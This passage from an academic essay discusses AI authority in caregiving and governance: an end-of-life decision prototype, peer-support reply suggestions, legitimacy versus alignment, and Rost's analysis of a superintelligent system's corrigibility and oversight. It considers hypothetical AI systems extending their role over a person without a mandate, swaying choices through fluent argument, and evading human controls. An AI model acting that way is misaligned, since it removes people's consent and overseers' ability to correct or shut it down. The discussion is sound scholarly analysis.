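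Participants said they agreed with the prototype's recommendation in 65 of the 75 cases (87 per cent), but in nine of those 65 it had recommended the opposite of what they had just chosen. It matched their own choices in only 56 cases (75 per cent). It is also unclear how much the prototype had learned about each person. A fixed rule that used no information about anyone's values, accepting CPR in the two scenarios with better prognoses and refusing it in the other three, would have matched 53 of the reported choices, although this rule was chosen with hindsight.

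The nine changes of mind are hard to interpret. The prototype's reasons may have helped people see what they really wanted, or people may have given up what they wanted because the argument was fluent. A patient who had lost capacity could not tell us which had happened. But Sim and colleagues cite evidence that human proxies misrepresent patients' wishes in about a third of cases, though we cannot compare that figure directly with results from a workshop.

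The participants disagreed about the prototype's role. One said she would sometimes prefer it to relatives who wanted her to live no matter what. Another thought the decision was too painful for a bot to make, and several wanted a human to have the final word. One man recalled that his mother had wanted a quiet death, but in her last hours he panicked and told the doctor the wrong thing. Sim and colleagues favour a system that acts as the patient's advocate, repeating and explaining her wishes without replacing human oversight. Such a system could have helped that man without having any authority over his mother. In Singapore, even a human proxy has limited authority over this decision. A lasting power of attorney takes effect only when the person loses capacity, and doctors need not follow the proxy's instructions about resuscitation.

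In *Is This Really a Human Peer Supporter?* (Sim, Lee and Choo, 2025), twelve trained peer supporters held text conversations, averaging about half an hour, with an AI system that played a distressed client, while another AI feature suggested replies. Nine of them used the suggestions, and the average adoption rate was 29 per cent. They usually edited a suggestion before sending it (21 times) or combined several (9 times), and copied one unchanged only 6 times. Six mental health professionals later reviewed the sessions and thought the supporters had missed signs of distress and given advice too early. Because the client was simulated, the study cannot show whether the suggestions would help anyone in real distress.

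Sim and Choo (2026), in *Redistributing Voice and Responsibility*, use these two studies, without adding new data, to argue that AI changes who speaks, who decides and who bears responsibility in care. They report that people in the planning study were wary when the system seemed to improve on their stated preferences, and that peer supporters felt overconfident suggestions took some responsibility away from them. In their view, AI often acquired authority through "perception rather than mandate". They recommend making it clear whether a system is advising someone, summarising what they said or speaking for them.

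There is less evidence about what people expect of AI in caring relationships more generally. *Relational Norms for Human-AI Cooperation* (2025) distinguishes functions that relationships can serve, including care, hierarchy and transaction, and argues that we need to work out which should apply to AI in a given role. *The Need for an Empirical Research Program Regarding Human–AI Relational Norms* (Reinecke, Earp and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier survey in which Americans expected a lot of care and little hierarchy between siblings, but more hierarchy and less care between a boss and an employee.

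Reinecke and colleagues propose asking the same questions about AI assistants, teachers and companions. They would then test whether the answers predict how a second group of people judges particular acts, such as an AI companion making light of someone's sadness. The paper has no results about AI yet. But the survey shows that people can expect a good deal of care from someone without expecting to take orders from them, and many might want an AI carer to have that kind of role, more like a sister's than a mother's.

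### Acceptance, alignment and entitlement

Suppose researchers carried out the study and nine people in ten said that an AI carer should be able to limit the spending of a man in decline. Designers and legislators would want to know this, but it would not give the system authority over the man. He may disagree, and the other people cannot consent for him. People may also defer to a system for reasons unrelated to entitlement, such as its fluent and sympathetic language, a danger that Sim and Choo point out. Conversely, a properly appointed deputy keeps her authority even if the confused man she acts for insists that she is a burglar.

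In *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, Abiri (2026) distinguishes legitimacy from alignment. Alignment concerns whether a system pursues the right objectives and behaves safely. Legitimacy, as Abiri uses the word, depends on whether the people subject to a power believe it is exercised rightfully. Social media companies let far more people publish and organise, yet the public still came to ask why a few firms should set the rules for speech. Abiri concludes that even a perfectly benevolent AI system could face a crisis of legitimacy.

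Legitimacy in this sense is social recognition, so it does not always coincide with moral entitlement or with alignment. The old man's system might pursue only what is good for him, and everyone he knows might accept it, even though neither he nor a court ever gave it authority over his money. Abiri proposes that the rules for AI be made in institutions people already accept, explained in familiar terms, and open to real challenge. Being able to challenge the rules would help the man get his card back. But the same measures could also make people comfortable with a power that nobody should have. Abiri sees a version of this problem in Meta's Oversight Board, a court-like body that reviews the company's decisions about content. The board may improve how Meta uses its power over speech, but it does not justify Meta having that power.

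Abiri takes the term "automatic authorities" from the philosopher Seth Lazar, who applies it to automated systems that exercise power by largely determining what people may know and have, and what their options will be. The old man's system fits this description even before it extends its role, because it chooses which messages he sees first and which appointment times he hears about. It can do this without telling him to do anything. "Authority" here means a kind of power, whether or not the system is entitled to it. Lazar argues that the people who design and deploy such systems owe those affected an explanation good enough for a reasonable person to determine whether that power is legitimate. If the system offers the man only morning appointments because it predicts he will be sharper then, he should be able to find that out, even if the prediction is correct.

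### A superintelligent authority

The old man's daughter can read his bank statements and judge how the system has treated him. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, considers what would happen if nobody could make such a judgment. He imagines a superintelligent system with authority over one limited area, such as checking that countries comply with a treaty. Human institutions keep their other powers, can suspend or dissolve the system, and must renew its mandate periodically. Rost also assumes that the system at least tries to do its job. He then assesses the arrangement on six dimensions.

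| Dimension | What it requires | Rost's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | A defensible basis for political authority, such as reasons that citizens can assess | Structural failure that calls for new theory |
| Accountability | Openness, answers to an overseer and effective sanctions | Failure that technical progress might remove |
| Corrigibility | Humans can correct the system or shut it down | Failure that technical progress might remove, though this is contested |
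| Non-domination | People can effectively contest what it does, so that it has no uncontrolled power to interfere | Structural failure that calls for new theory |
| Subsidiarity | It acts only where lower levels of government cannot, and its remit does not spread | Structural failure that better institutions might fix |
| Institutional resilience | Government can carry on if the system fails | Structural failure that better institutions might fix |

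Rost calls a failure structural if it would persist however people set up the arrangement and would get worse as the gap in ability widened. His analysis supports some of the four findings better than others.

The finding about legitimacy depends on whether people could follow the system's reasoning if they had full access to it. If they only lack the tools to inspect it, Rost accepts that engineers may solve the problem. He thinks a superintelligent system would probably reason in ways no human could follow, because its advantage would come from reasoning that way. But checking an answer is often much easier than finding it. The system might locate a hidden weapons factory by a method nobody understands, and inspectors could then visit the site to check. So the finding holds for decisions that people cannot check afterwards, and Rost does not show that every decision in the system's area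 would be of this kind.

Rost takes his account of non-domination from the philosopher Philip Pettit, who holds that people are unfree if someone could interfere with them arbitrarily, even if that person never does. A system that could evade every human control would dominate people in this sense. Whether a system could do so is the problem of corrigibility, which Rost thinks technical progress might solve. If engineers built controls it could not evade, it is not obvious that the system would still have uncontrolled power. The failure of non-domination therefore seems less independent of technology than Rost's classification suggests.

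Rost's finding about resilience follows largely from his decision to imagine a single system, which creates a single point of failure. He says himself that several systems checking one another might do better. His argument about subsidiarity is stronger. Legislatures might keep giving the system new tasks because it did the old ones well, a crisis might push it beyond its mandate, and the boundaries of its area might be vague. These predictions about politics are plausible. The old man could lose control of his affairs in a similar way if he handed over his tablets in spring, his bills in summer and his diary in autumn, each time for a good reason.

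Rost considers the objection that he has rigged the test by judging a superhuman system by standards from democratic theory that assume people can understand their rulers. He replies that the framework gives varied results for existing institutions, with central banks, for example, doing fairly well on accountability. But he tests each of these institutions on only one of the six dimensions, and he says that failing any one makes a proposal inadequate. He also admits that no existing institution meets all six perfectly. We would need to know how a central bank does on all six before concluding much from a superintelligent system's failure.

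His most useful point is that the checks depend on one another. If a central bank explains itself badly, legislators can still question its governor and eventually replace her, because they can see what has happened to prices. If overseers cannot judge anything a system does, they cannot assess its explanations or tell when to replace it, so the checks fail together. This could happen to the old man even if his system is not superintelligent. He may be unable to check it himself, but his daughter, his doctor and a judge can check it for him if they have their own information. If all three rely on the system's record of his tablets and its summary of his spending, one error there could mislead them all.
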